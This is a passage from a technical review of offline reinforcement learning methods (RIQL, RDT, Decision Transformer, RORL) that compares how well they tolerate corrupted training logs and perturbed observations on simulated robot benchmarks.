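In the RIQL paper, Yang and colleagues tested which half of IQL makes it robust by changing one half at a time, with all four elements of the Hopper and Walker2d logs corrupted at a rate of 0.1. When they kept the expectile regression but trained the policy to maximise $Q$, the score dropped to nearly zero, far below plain imitation. Removing the expectile regression while keeping weighted imitation also lowered the score, but the method still worked. So IQL's robustness comes mainly from training its policy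 by weighted imitation.

### Limiting the pull of a false entry

IQL still fails badly when the next states are false. On Hopper it scored 76.3 with random noise in the actions and 1.3 with random noise in the next states. Yang and colleagues traced this to the value targets, $r + \gamma V(s')$. In 2,048 samples taken after training, false next states gave the targets a heavy-tailed distribution, with extreme values far more common than in a normal distribution. Corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution's shape. A plausible reason is that a corrupted reward stays between $-30$ and $30$, but a false next state makes $V$ extrapolate to a posture the robot never had, so its estimate can be almost any number.

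Under the squared loss, an entry pulls on the Q-function in proportion to its error, so extreme targets dominate training. RIQL replaces the squared loss with the Huber loss, where $x$ is the difference between the target and the current estimate:

$$\ell_\delta(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & |x| \le \delta,\\ |x| - \delta/2 & |x| > \delta. \end{cases}$$

Under the Huber loss, an entry's pull on the fit stops growing once its error exceeds the threshold $\delta$. For example, if $\delta = 1$ and two entries have errors of 0.5 and 50, the second pulls 100 times as hard as the first under the squared loss but only twice as hard under the Huber loss. The false entry still has some pull, but the true entries can outweigh it.

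(The paper's appendix describes the effect of $\delta$ the opposite way round from this formula, with small values bringing the loss closer to the squared loss. Its recommended settings are therefore hard to interpret without the code.)

RIQL also normalises the observations, using one mean and one standard deviation per dimension for states and next states together:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i + s'_i), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(s_i-\mu)^2 + (s'_i-\mu)^2\right].$$

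Corruption affects states and next states independently, so normalising them with separate statistics could put them on different scales. $V$ takes both as inputs and needs them on the same scale. Normalisation does little for offline learning on clean data, but it improved IQL in most of the corrupted-data settings that Yang and colleagues tried, probably because it stops dimensions with large values from dominating.

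### Doubting what is in the log

Standard implementations of IQL train two Q-functions and use the lower estimate. Yang and colleagues found that this helped against most corruption but hurt when the next states were corrupted. With heavy-tailed targets, taking the minimum repeatedly selects extremely low values. Training $V$ on these values lowers the next round of targets, and as this repeats, the estimates diverge towards minus infinity.

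RIQL instead trains $K$ Q-functions, three or five in practice, and takes their $\alpha$-quantile $Q_\alpha(s,a)$. With five functions and $\alpha = 0.25$, this is the second-lowest estimate. With two functions and $\alpha = 0$, it is the old minimum. For normally distributed estimates with mean $m(s,a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Q(s,a)$,

$$\mathbb E[Q_\alpha(s,a)] \approx m(s,a) - k\,\sigma_Q(s,a),$$

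where $k$ depends on $K$ and $\alpha$. The second-lowest of five sits about half a standard deviation below the mean, close to where the minimum of two sits, but a single network that has gone astray can no longer set the value alone.

$Q_\alpha$ replaces $Q$ in two places, which lowers the value that $V(s)$ learns from and shrinks the weight $\exp(\beta A)$ with which the policy copies an entry. Both effects are strongest where the Q-functions disagree. Yang and colleagues found that corrupted entries carried a larger penalty than clean ones.

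RIQL penalises uncertain samples inside the dataset, whereas ordinary pessimism, as in EDAC or RORL, penalises actions outside it. All three methods measure uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble. Suppose a corrupted record shows a nearly horizontal walker applying a gentle torque and walking on. A conventional pessimistic method treats that record as evidence and lowers the values of actions that the log doesn't support, while RIQL lowers the value of the record itself.

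Disagreement among the Q-functions is an imperfect sign of corrupted data, since they may also disagree about a true event that appears only once in the log. How heavily to penalize disagreement also depends on the type of corruption. For corrupted next states on Hopper, Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.5$, the median, which applies no penalty when the estimates are symmetrically distributed.

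Their tests of RIQL with one part removed fit this account. The quantile helped most against corrupted states and actions, the Huber loss helped most against corrupted rewards and next states, and normalisation helped against all four. When all four were corrupted together, removing the Huber loss hurt performance most.

### Scores by corrupted element

The main benchmark, from 2023, applies the standard corruption rate and scale to the medium-replay logs of HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Scores in the table are averages over the three robots, with random corruption listed first and adversarial corruption second. Behaviour cloning simply imitates every logged action, and MSG is another pessimistic ensemble method.

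| Corrupted element | Behaviour cloning | EDAC | MSG | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 21.5 / 22.9 | 1.0 / 12.4 | 2.1 / 6.7 | 23.7 / 48.3 | 33.5 / 34.4 | 39.4 / 52.2 |
| Actions | 25.7 / 11.6 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 38.3 / 21.9 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 72.7 / 53.8 |
| Rewards | 23.8 / 23.8 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 20.3 / 26.6 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 |
| Next states | 23.8 / 23.8 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 7.2 / −0.3 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 57.6 / 54.0 |
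| Average | 23.7 / 20.5 | 23.5 / 21.7 | 17.0 / 13.7 | 35.5 / 26.6 | 43.6 / 33.1 | 60.0 / 56.2 |
| Loss against clean training | 0.4% / 13.4% | 68.5% / 71.2% | 61.5% / 69.9% | 42.3% / 66.8% | 31.2% / 46.0% | 17.0% / 22.0% |

Behaviour cloning's score falls only 0.4% under random corruption, but that figure overstates its robustness. The method doesn't use rewards or next states, so half of the tests don't affect it. In the other half, its score is about 10% lower with noisy states and 8% higher with noisy actions, and the two changes nearly cancel. Its score also had little room to fall, since its average on clean data was about 24.

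EDAC had one of the highest average scores on clean data, about 75 judging by its percentage loss, and it lost the most under corruption. Random noise in the actions barely harms it, and on Hopper it scored 100.8 in that test, ahead of RIQL's 90.6. Its score drops to about zero when states or next states are corrupted. EDAC uses a logged action only as an input to the Q-function, and its policy is free to choose a different one. Imitation copies the logged action, which probably explains EDAC's advantage when actions are noisy. An ensemble alone clearly doesn't make a method robust to corrupted data. On Walker2d, EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive to corrupted states, rewards and next states at a corruption rate of 10%.

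RIQL improves most over IQL when next states are corrupted, the problem for which Yang and colleagues introduced the Huber loss. Its weakest result under random corruption is with corrupted states, where it gains only 6 points over IQL. Yang and colleagues attribute this to an additional distribution shift, because the policy trains on corrupted states but acts on accurate ones. Adversarial corruption of states hurt RIQL and CQL less than random noise did, and CQL beat RIQL on Hopper by 78.0 to 50.8.

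When a method copies actions, random errors in them tend to average out, but an adversary can push them in a harmful direction. On Walker2d, RIQL scored 66.1 with adversarial action changes at a corruption scale of 1. When Yang and colleagues doubled the scale to 2, it scored 7.9, and none of the other methods scored above 10. With random action noise at scale 2, RIQL scored 82.9.

Imitation can also fail when the data lack good behaviour to copy. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. Yang and colleagues lowered the corruption rate to 20% and the corruption scale for states and next states to 0.3 because the learners were so sensitive there. Behaviour cloning and EDAC still scored zero on every task, while IQL averaged 19.4 and RIQL 34.5. A learner needs value estimates to tell which logged actions lead towards the goal, even when it learns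 those estimates from partly false data.

RIQL's margin in these benchmarks comes partly from tuning. Yang and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of $K$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ and chose one for each log and each corrupted element, while IQL kept the same settings throughout. Somebody with a real corrupted log might not know which element is wrong, and would have no clean simulator in which to compare settings. The tests with all elements corrupted are more reassuring, since RIQL also led there, at corruption rates of 10% and 20%. RIQL trains only slightly slower than IQL, taking 9.2 seconds per 1,000 steps compared with 8.7 for IQL and 14.1 for EDAC.

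### Predicting actions from a sequence

Both IQL and RIQL still use value targets, so errors can spread between states. The Decision Transformer (DT), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, has no value targets. It treats a logged trajectory as a sequence and trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from the recent past:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DT}} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\big\|\pi_\theta(\text{recent history},\, R_t,\, s_t) - a_t\big\|^2\right], \qquad R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}.$$

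$K$ is now the sequence length, 20 steps in the experiments below, and $R_t$ is the return-to-go, the sum of the remaining rewards. At deployment the user specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with high returns in the log. A false reward still enters the return-to-go of every earlier step in the trajectory, but random errors partly cancel in the sum.

The history helps when a state is false, because the robot's position can still be largely inferred from the previous nineteen steps. In the RIQL benchmark, DT averaged 51.1 with random noise in the states, ahead of RIQL's 39.4. Xu and colleagues built on this strength in RDT, which they train to predict rewards as well as actions, and added three protections.

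Embedding dropout protects the inputs. The model first converts each state, action and return-to-go into a vector of learned features, $h$. During training, RDT sets a random share $p$ of these features to zero:

$$\tilde h = M(p) \odot h, \qquad p = 0.1 \text{ or } 0.2,$$

where $M(p)$ is a random mask of zeros and ones. The model can't then rely too heavily on any one feature, which may come from a false reading. Xu and colleagues also tried dropping whole states, or individual dimensions of the raw states, and both worked less well. A corrupted trajectory has less redundant information to spare, they argue, so deleting raw entries throws away too much. Dropping half of the features or more also hurt.

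A second protection reduces the weight of labels that the model predicts badly. If $e_a$ is the distance between the predicted and the logged action, and $e_r$ the corresponding error for the reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RDT}} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_t \left(w_a e_a^2 + w_r e_r^2\right)\right], \qquad w_a = e^{-\beta_a e_a^2}, \quad w_r = e^{-\beta_r e_r^2}.$$

Training treats the weights as constants when it computes gradients, so an action label with error $e_a$ contributes a gradient of magnitude $2e_a\exp(-\beta_a e_a^2)$ with respect to the predicted action. This magnitude rises until the error reaches $1/\sqrt{2\beta_a}$, then falls towards zero. At $\beta_a = 1$, it is 0.78 for an error of 0.5 and below 0.001 for an error of 3. Under the Huber loss, the label with the larger error would still contribute the maximum gradient.

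Ignoring outliers almost completely is risky when a true but unusual action looks like an error. The right strength also varies widely between tasks. For data with corrupted actions, Xu and colleagues set $\beta_a$ to 1 for the walking robots, 10 for a robotic hand and 30 for a robot arm in a kitchen.

### Overwriting suspect entries

Low weights leave the false entries in the log, where they continue to serve as inputs. Halfway through training, RDT begins to replace them. It keeps a running mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of the prediction errors and computes

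$$z = \frac{e - \mu_e}{\sigma_e}$$

for each sampled action or reward. If $z$ exceeds a threshold of 5 or 6, the model's prediction permanently replaces the logged entry. (The paper's printed condition multiplies the threshold by $\sigma_e$ again, which looks like a slip, since $z$ already accounts for it.) After correcting a reward, RDT recalculates the return-to-go.

The delay gives the model time to learn what normal entries look like. Early in training, many of the entries it flagged were clean. By epoch 50 of 100, 80% to 90% of the flagged actions were corrupted. The distance between the repaired actions and the originals shrank almost to zero as training went on.

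RDT does not repair states, because performance dropped when Xu and colleagues tried it. States are harder to predict than actions because the model must learn the physics of the environment, and in the kitchen tasks a state has 60 dimensions while an action has 9. In the experiments, RDT corrected actions only when actions were corrupted, and likewise for rewards, but a real user may not know which part of the data is corrupted.

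### When the log is small

Xu and colleagues focused on small logs, where a learner has fewer correct entries to offset the corrupted ones. They kept 10% of the trajectories for the three walking robots and 1% for the robotic hand, which left between 10,000 and about 33,000 transitions per log. They used the full kitchen logs. The table gives the 2024 averages over nine tasks, again with random corruption first and adversarial second.

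| Corrupted element | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | DT | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 27.2 / 31.2 | 25.4 / 32.0 | 46.0 / 48.4 | 53.6 / 56.0 |
| Actions | 26.6 / 6.3 | 28.0 / 19.2 | 38.5 / 22.1 | 56.3 / 45.3 |
| Rewards | 38.9 / 38.9 | 34.7 / 39.2 | 50.9 / 54.7 | 63.5 / 61.5 |
| Average | 31.1 / 25.5 | 29.3 / 30.1 | 45.1 / 41.7 | 57.8 / 54.3 |

RDT had the best score in 24 of the 27 random-corruption tests. Its largest gain over DT came with adversarial changes to the actions, the corruption that damages imitation most, where RDT scored 45.3 and DT scored 22.1. RIQL did slightly worse than behaviour cloning under random corruption. CQL averaged 3.8, and UWMSG, a version of MSG that gives uncertain samples less weight, averaged 3.5. The main difficulty seems to be learning a usable Q-function from so few transitions, many of them corrupted. RIQL improved when Xu and colleagues gave its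 policy the same transformer as RDT, most of all on the robotic hand, but it still did not outperform RDT.

Of RDT's three protections, the error-based weights contributed most, but none matched the full method alone. Reward prediction helped on some tasks when states or actions were corrupted, but it could do harm when rewards were corrupted, because the model then learned from bad labels.

The scores are much closer on full logs. When the three walking robots' full medium-replay logs were randomly corrupted, RDT averaged 53.3, DT 48.9 and RIQL 47.0. RDT's lead over RIQL came entirely from corrupted states, where it scored 46.9 and RIQL 22.7. Because the data are stored as trajectories, a corrupted state is also the previous step's corrupted next state, which makes this test harder for RIQL than the one in its own paper. RIQL scored higher than RDT with corrupted actions (57.8 to 54.0) and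 corrupted rewards (60.4 to 59.0).

Xu and colleagues also stopped RIQL after 1,000 epochs on these full logs and acknowledge that it may need more. In the RIQL paper, it averaged 72.7 with false actions and 70.5 with false rewards after 3,000 epochs. But comparisons between the two papers are unreliable. At the same corruption rate and scale, DT averaged 20.7 with noisy actions in the RIQL paper and 52.4 in the RDT paper, so implementation details can matter more than the choice of method. The safest reading is that RDT is the better choice for small logs and false states, and RIQL is at least competitive when the log is large and the states are uncorrupted.

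### A newer mixture of imitation and values

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) returns to maximising a Q-function but ties the policy to the log more flexibly. For each logged state, the policy generates several candidate actions $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_N$. Training pulls each candidate towards the logged action $a$ and pushes it away from the other candidates, so that its target is

$$a - \sum_{k \ne i} w_{ik}\,(\hat a_k - \hat a_i),$$

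with larger weights $w_{ik}$ for closer neighbours. A second term in the loss moves all candidates towards higher Q-values. The repulsion keeps a variety of actions in play, from which the Q-function can favour the better ones. On clean D4RL logs, the method averages 72, compared with 64 for IQL and 76 for ReBRAC, an older method that also combines imitation with a Q-function.

Its developers report that performance stays close to the clean level when data quality falls, while competing methods perform poorly. But the degraded logs accurately record random actions, so a Q-function can learn that those actions were poor. False rewards or next states would distort what it learns, and the method trains its Q-functions by standard regression, without a Huber loss or any other limit on outliers.

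## Does a smoothed policy survive corrupted training data?

A smoothed policy probably does not survive corrupted training data when the logged states are false. In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues trained RORL on corrupted logs, found that it failed, and attributed the failure to the corruption. But the logs were so small and narrow that RORL might have failed on clean copies too.

### The combined test

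Xu and colleagues trained RORL, RIQL, DT and RDT on logs with mixed random corruption of states, actions and rewards, at the usual rate and scale. They then tested the policies on perturbed observations, with perturbation radii of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The perturbations were random noise and the action-difference attack, which targeted a separate IQL policy they had trained on clean data. The paper's standard procedure averages each score over four training runs, with ten episodes per run.

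The test covers two groups of tasks. In Kitchen, a robot arm works in a simulated kitchen. In Adroit, a robotic hand opens a door, uses a hammer or moves an object. The Adroit logs come from an expert, and Xu and colleagues kept only 1% of the trajectories.

| Log | Trajectories | Transitions | Transitions without any error (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen-complete | 19 | 3,680 | 880 |
| kitchen-partial | 613 | 136,950 | 32,900 |
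| kitchen-mixed | 613 | 136,950 | 32,900 |
| door, hammer, relocate (1% each) | 50 each | 10,000 each | 2,400 each |

The last column counts the 24% of transitions in which every element escapes mixed corruption.

The combined test omits the three walking robots, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work. The RORL paper measured resistance to perturbed observations only on those robots, so RORL's success under attack and its failure in the combined test come from different tasks.

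Xu and colleagues write that RORL "fails on these tasks due to data corruption". They plot its scores but give no numbers in a table or the text. The score at radius zero, where observations are accurate, matters most, and their explanation implies that it was already low. If RORL had scored well there and collapsed at a radius of 0.3, the perturbations would have been the obvious cause.

A low score at radius zero also makes the scores at other radii uninformative about smoothing. If the hand never opens the door with accurate readings, it can't do any worse with false ones, however steady its responses are. The experiment therefore tests whether RORL can learn from these corrupted logs, but provides almost no evidence about whether smoothing still works after such training.

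### Was corruption the cause?

In this experiment RORL never trained on clean data, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the corruption hurt its performance. Results for other methods in the same paper suggest that this baseline could have been close to zero.

UWMSG is the most useful comparison because it also trains a Q-ensemble and optimizes its policy for high Q-values. The table shows average scores from Xu and colleagues' tests with randomly corrupted states, actions and rewards, corrupted one at a time. The corruption rate and scale are the same in every column.

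| Method | How it learns to act | Walking robots, full logs | Walking robots, 10% of logs | Kitchen | Adroit, 1% of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWMSG | Maximises pessimistic Q-values | 35.6 | 10.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| CQL | Maximises pessimistic Q-values | 31.0 | 7.9 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| RIQL | Weighted imitation | 47.0 | 13.7 | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | Plain imitation | 26.6 | 9.1 | 25.3 | 58.9 |

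On the full walking logs, UWMSG performs fairly well under two of the three kinds of corruption. It averaged 47.4 with noisy actions and 51.3 with false rewards, and its score of 49.9 on HalfCheetah with noisy actions was the best of eight methods. On Kitchen and Adroit, it scored between −0.3 and 0.4 in all 36 combinations of task, corrupted element and random or adversarial attack. These scores look more like those of a method that can't learn the tasks from those logs. If corruption were the main cause, the scores would probably vary with the corrupted element, since false states and false rewards affect a Q-function quite differently.

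Such a method could fail even on accurate data if the data covers too few actions. Suppose all fifty demonstrations show the hand gripping the door handle properly. They include no grips that slip, so the Q-function can't learn from them that other grips are worse, and only pessimism keeps the policy away from those grips. If ten networks trained on the same demonstrations happen to assign similar values to an untried grip, pessimism doesn't help either. Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by copying the demonstrated grip. It doesn't use rewards, and in the tests with corrupted rewards it averaged 69.7 on Adroit, while UWMSG and CQL both averaged −0.1 on the same states and actions.

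Replacing UWMSG's policy network with the transformer from RDT did not improve results. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning Q-values, which again suggests that the problem lies in the value estimates rather than the policy.

*Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) explains UWMSG's results differently from RORL's. Its first version notes that UWMSG and RIQL do better on the full walking logs, and concludes that methods built on value targets depend on large datasets. RORL is also built on value targets, so its failure on the same small logs could have the same explanation. Neither version of the paper gives a reason for treating RORL differently.

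In that first version, the combined test added random noise only to the actions, and RORL still did badly. Q-ensembles handle this kind of corruption better than any other kind. On the full walking logs, it barely reduced the performance of EDAC, a close relative of RORL. The logs are therefore a more likely cause of RORL's poor result than the noise, although action noise might do more harm when the log is small.

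RORL's results on clean Kitchen and Adroit logs would settle the matter. Yang and colleagues trained it on clean Adroit logs, where it ranked among the top two methods on half of them, so it can handle the robotic hand. But they used full logs. If fifty trajectories are 1% of an expert log, the full log has about 5,000 trajectories and a million transitions. Success with a million transitions is weak evidence of how RORL would do with 10,000, and its performance on Kitchen remains an open question.

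The choice of settings may also have hurt RORL, since Yang and colleagues had tuned its radii to each dataset. Xu and colleagues list their settings for RDT but not for RORL. By default, they train methods other than the sequence models for a million steps, compared with three million in the RORL paper. Poorly chosen radii could matter more than the shorter schedule, which is probably harmless on such small datasets because they found it long enough for RIQL to converge.

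Corruption can also cause failure by itself. EDAC learns well from the full walking logs when they are clean, but either false states or false next states alone brought its score down to about zero, and the mixed corruption in the combined test includes both. So RORL had at least two sufficient reasons to fail, and the test can't separate them.

### Where false entries enter RORL's losses

RORL's equations show which losses use each logged element. The table lists only direct uses, because every error in a Q-function also affects the policy later.

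| False element | Fit to the value target | Smoothing of the Q-functions | Uncertainty penalty | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Input of the Q-functions | Held fixed while the state varies | Not used | Not used |
| Reward | Part of the target | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| State | Input of the Q-functions | Centre of the box | Centre of the box | Place where the policy trains, and centre of its smoothing box |
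| Next state | Part of the target | Not used | Not used | Not used |

The losses count every logged transition in full, even a suspicious one, unlike in RIQL. The uncertainty penalty applies to actions that the policy proposes near logged states, and the minimum over the ensemble applies to the next step.

**Noisy actions** are the mildest case. The Q-functions learn to associate the outcome of the real torque with a slightly different torque, which blurs the value estimates across neighbouring actions. If the noise is symmetric, the estimates can still peak near the best action. RORL's policy, like EDAC's, never copies logged actions, and EDAC tolerates such noise well on the walking robots. This suggests, but does not show, that RORL would do as well, and nothing in its smoothing losses seems likely to reverse the result.

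**False rewards** shift the value target by up to about 30 points in either direction. RORL fits all ten Q-functions to the same target with a squared loss, which doesn't limit the influence of outliers. The error pulls all ten in the same direction, so taking their minimum can't remove it.

Smoothing then spreads the error to the states around the logged one. If a false reward makes a logged value too low compared with its surroundings, training pulls the surrounding values down. The loss uses unequal weights to guard against overestimation on clean data, but here they would spread falsely low values four times as strongly as falsely high ones. The same loss also pulls the logged value back towards its neighbours, but this corrects the error only weakly where the neighbours have no logged rewards to hold them in place. This effect follows from the formula, but nobody has measured it in RORL.

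Experiments with related methods suggest that false rewards badly harm some methods that maximise a Q-function, but not all of them. On the walking robots, random reward corruption badly hurt EDAC, while UWMSG coped fairly well in the later paper. PARS, another method that learns Q-functions, did better still in a comparison that its developers published in *Response to Reviewer snRz*. They corrupted 30% of the rewards in the usual way and found that PARS, which they had not designed for corrupted data, beat RIQL once they scaled the rewards by more than 100. They took RIQL's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning it, so the margin is less certain than it would be in a direct comparison.

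Smoothing applies most directly to **false states**, but it steadies the Q-functions and the policy around states the robot was never in. On Walker2d, random corruption typically moves a state about 2.4 standard deviations from the true one in straight-line distance ($\sqrt{17/3}$). The farthest corner of RORL's Q-smoothing box, with its attack setting of 0.03, is only 0.12 from the centre. The box around a false state therefore doesn't reach the true state, so smoothing can't average the two.

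The uncertainty penalty probably helps little with the logged action at the false state, however odd the posture, because all ten Q-functions train on that state repeatedly and gradually come to disagree less about the action. For other actions there, the disagreement can persist, and the penalty lowers their values. In trajectory storage, this also affects the preceding transition, because the false state is its next state and its value target uses the policy's own action there. The penalty thus lowers the value of a good step because the reading that followed it was wrong. This effect of the penalty is again inferred, but Xu and colleagues did observe the broader pattern. UWMSG and RIQL were very sensitive to false states, which they attribute to value targets that depend on the next state.

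(Smoothing has another meaning in work on corrupted data, which invites confusion. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* starts from the hypothesis that corruption leads training to sharp minima, where a small change to the network's weights raises the loss a lot. Its remedy is an optimiser that looks for flatter minima. RORL instead limits how much the output changes when the observation does. A network can be flat in one sense and steep in the other, so success with that optimiser would not be evidence for RORL.)

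### The downward spiral

Besides adding errors to individual targets, false next states can set off the downward spiral that Yang and colleagues found in IQL. The spiral occurred when IQL took the lower of two Q-values, but not when it used a single Q-function. RORL takes the lowest of ten, so the effect should be stronger.

A simplified calculation shows how much harder. Suppose the Q-values at the next step are normally distributed around a common mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the lower of two lies $0.56\sigma$ below the mean, and the lowest of ten lies $1.54\sigma$ below. Call this factor $k$. Every value target carries the shortfall, and each passes it on to the step before. If $\sigma$ stays constant, the total shortfall settles at

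$$\frac{\gamma k\sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about $56\sigma$ with two Q-functions and $152\sigma$ with ten. If the Q-functions disagreed by $\sigma = 1$ point at every step, RORL's values would fall by about 150 points. On a clean log with good coverage, $\sigma$ is small and the reduction is ordinary pessimism.

Trouble starts if the disagreement grows with the size of the values. Let $\sigma = \rho|Q|$, where $\rho$ is the disagreement as a share of the value. For negative values, each round of training then gives

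$$Q \leftarrow r + \gamma(1+k\rho)\,Q.$$

If $\gamma(1+k\rho)$ exceeds 1, values that start far enough below zero fall without limit. That requires $\rho$ to exceed 1.8% with two Q-functions, but only 0.7% with ten. The minimum only shrinks positive values towards zero, which may be why large ensembles stay stable on the clean walking logs. Corrupted rewards and next states can both push some values below zero and make the Q-functions disagree more.

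RORL's uncertainty penalty would add to the fall, since it lowers values in proportion to the same disagreement. The thresholds are only a guide, because real networks share parameters between states and don't follow the one-line recursion. The spiral has been observed in IQL but is still only a prediction for RORL. EDAC's collapse under false next states is consistent with that prediction, since EDAC also takes a minimum over its ensemble.

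RORL's policy maximises Q, so all these errors reach it unfiltered. When Yang and colleagues replaced IQL's weighted imitation with Q maximisation, that change alone ruined its performance on corrupted Hopper and Walker2d logs. Those were not tiny expert logs, so dataset size can't explain the result. RORL's smoothing term keeps the policy's actions similar in similar states, whether or not those actions are good.

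Trained on the full walking logs, RORL would probably tolerate random noise in the actions but perform much worse if the rewards were corrupted. If the states or next states were corrupted, it would probably fail even with unperturbed observations at test time.

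## Does a method that tolerates corrupted data withstand perturbed observations?

Training with a method that tolerates corrupted data does not by itself make a policy resistant to perturbed observations. RIQL and the Decision Transformer (DT) can both learn usable policies from corrupted logs, but in the combined test both lost a lot of performance as the perturbation radius grew. RDT's performance stayed steady up to a radius of 0.5, the largest that Xu and colleagues tried, but it is much less clear why.

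### RIQL and DT under false readings

RIQL protects against corrupted data by changing how much each data point counts during training. The trained policy is an ordinary network that takes in one observation at a time, and no term in its loss makes it choose similar actions in similar states. A small error in an observation can therefore change the action a lot.

DT has more information to use, since it bases each action on the last 20 steps. When 30% of the logged states are false, about 6 of the 20 states it sees in training are wrong, but the other 14 are accurate. Under perturbed observations, all 20 are slightly wrong once the episode is under way, so DT has no accurate state to rely on, although random errors partly cancel over the 20 steps.

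In the first version of the RDT paper, the main combined test used training data with random noise in the actions, and the appendix added runs with corrupted states or rewards. Xu and colleagues write that, with noisy actions, the performance of RIQL and DT dropped significantly as the perturbation radius increased, while RDT remained stable. The final version uses mixed corruption in its main test, and its appendix reports separate runs with only the states, actions or rewards corrupted. RDT performed best on both Kitchen and Adroit in all three.

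The comparison is probably a little unfair to RIQL, because the action-difference attack targets an IQL policy and so may work better against RIQL, which builds on IQL, than against the two transformers. But RIQL's performance also fell under random noise, which doesn't target any policy.

### Starting score and retained share

A curve of score against radius mixes two quantities. Let $S(\varepsilon)$ be a method's score at radius $\varepsilon$. Then

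$$S(\varepsilon) = S(0) \times R(\varepsilon), \qquad R(\varepsilon) = \frac{S(\varepsilon)}{S(0)}.$$

$S(0)$ measures how well the method learned from the corrupted log, and the retained share $R(\varepsilon)$ measures how well its policy withstands perturbed observations. A method can have the highest curve at every radius just because its $S(0)$ is highest.

The starting scores for the single-element runs should match those in the main benchmark, which uses the same random corruption and accurate observations. Xu and colleagues report the benchmark's exact average scores. The last two columns, calculated from those averages, show the share of its score that RDT must keep to match a rival whose observations are still accurate.

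| Corrupted element and tasks | RIQL | DT | RDT | Share needed to match unperturbed DT | Share needed to match unperturbed RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, Kitchen | 28.3 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 76% | 65% |
| States, Adroit | 38.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 90% | 41% |
| Actions, Kitchen | 31.5 | 23.1 | 43.1 | 54% | 73% |
| Actions, Adroit | 39.6 | 73.2 | 96.5 | 76% | 41% |
| Rewards, Kitchen | 46.3 | 44.6 | 54.9 | 81% | 84% |
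| Rewards, Adroit | 39.1 | 83.8 | 104.1 | 80% | 38% |

On Adroit, RDT could lose more than half its score and still beat a RIQL policy with unperturbed observations, so its lead over RIQL there is almost no evidence that it resists perturbation. The comparison with DT is more informative, particularly with false states on Adroit, where RDT leads by only 9 points before perturbation.

RDT also starts well ahead of DT in the mixed test. In the first version of the paper, RDT's Kitchen score under mixed corruption is about 40% higher than DT's, so RDT could lose 29% of its score before falling to DT's unperturbed level.

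In the runs with noisy actions, at least, RDT retains a larger share of its score than DT and RIQL as the radius grows. Xu and colleagues report that it starts higher and loses less, so its advantage isn't only a higher starting score. The size of the difference in retained share is uncertain, because they publish the scores at larger radii only as curves.

Equal losses in points can hide very different shares. If all three methods lost 20 points on Adroit after training on false states, RDT would keep 79% of its score, DT 76% and RIQL 48%. The low starting scores also make RIQL's curves hard to interpret. In the first version, RIQL averaged only 12.6 on Adroit with noisy actions and accurate observations, so it had hardly anything to lose. (The final version gives 39.6 for the same condition, another sign of how much these scores depend on implementation.)

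### Do false states in the log prepare a policy for false readings?

A method that tolerates corrupted data should arguably also withstand perturbed observations, provided the corruption is in the states. Suppose a logged state is wrong but the action beside it is correct. A method that imitates the log then learns to give the right action for a wrong reading, which is what it must do when observations are perturbed at deployment. With a squared loss, the best response to a reading is the average of the logged actions over all the true states that could have produced it, and averaging makes the response less sensitive to small changes in the reading. False rewards do not train this ability, because the states stay accurate.

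Xu and colleagues also found that RDT's performance declined at high rates of state corruption. They attribute this to the mismatch between the distorted states in training and the accurate ones at deployment. If that is right, some noise at deployment would reduce that mismatch.

The errors in training are larger than those at deployment, though. Random corruption at the standard scale typically moves a 60-dimensional Kitchen state about 4.5 standard deviations in straight-line distance ($\sqrt{60/3}$). Random noise at deployment moves it about 2.2 at a radius of 0.5 and 0.45 at a radius of 0.1. As on Walker2d, the log contains practically no states with small errors, so a flexible network could learn to respond steadily far from the true states and still react sharply to small errors near them.

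The single-element runs could test this if one compared the shares of the starting score retained after training on false states and on false rewards. Kitchen is poorly suited to this comparison because DT starts at 33.3 with false states and 44.6 with false rewards. To match the other policy's score, the one trained on false states would have to keep a share 1.34 times as large, for example 80% when the other keeps 60%. On Adroit, DT starts at 84.7 and 83.8, respectively, so any clear gap between the two curves at a large radius would come from a difference in the retained share. Xu and colleagues compare methods within each kind of corruption but not the kinds with each other, and nothing in their text suggests that false states helped.

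*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* reports a related experiment that suggests caution. It trained policies on logs that included perturbed actions, then disturbed the actions that the simulated robots executed. Training on those logs brought no significant improvement. The parallel is loose, because a policy takes observations as inputs and can learn to discount errors in them, but it cannot directly observe a disturbance applied after it chooses an action. The study also found that robustness at deployment depended on how many different states and actions the training data covered. Such coverage may matter as much as corruption in the Adroit runs, where each log contains only fifty expert demonstrations.

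Xu and colleagues report perturbation results only for policies trained on corrupted logs. These results show that RDT's policy is steady under perturbation after such training, but not whether the corruption made it more or less steady. A clearer answer would require training the same methods on accurate logs and deploying them with perturbed observations.

### What keeps RDT steady?

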